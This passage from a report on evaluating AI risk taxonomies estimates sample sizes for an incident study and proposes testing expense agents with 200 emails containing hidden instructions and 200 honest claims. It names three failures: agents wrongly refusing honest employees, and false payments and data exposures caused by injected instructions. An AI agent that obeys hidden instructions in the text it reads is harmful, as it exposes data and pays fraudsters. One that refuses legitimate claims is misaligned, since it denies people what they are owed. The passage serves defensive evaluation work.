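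Measuring the effect on harm would be expensive because it would require a large study. Suppose 20% of systems have an incident within a year when teams work as usual, and a taxonomy reduces that to 15%. A study would need about 900 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lee and colleagues had 24 participants in all. Teams with a taxonomy might also report more incidents because they know what to look for, so the researchers would have to monitor every system in the same way.

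A cheaper version of the study could test the finished systems right away. Researchers would send every expense agent the same 200 emails with hidden instructions and the same 200 awkward but honest claims, then count the false payments, the data exposures and the honest employees turned away. This would show whether teams that began with a list of risks had built agents that were harder to steal from. It would miss any problems the testers hadn't thought of, so following the systems for a year or two would still be worthwhile.
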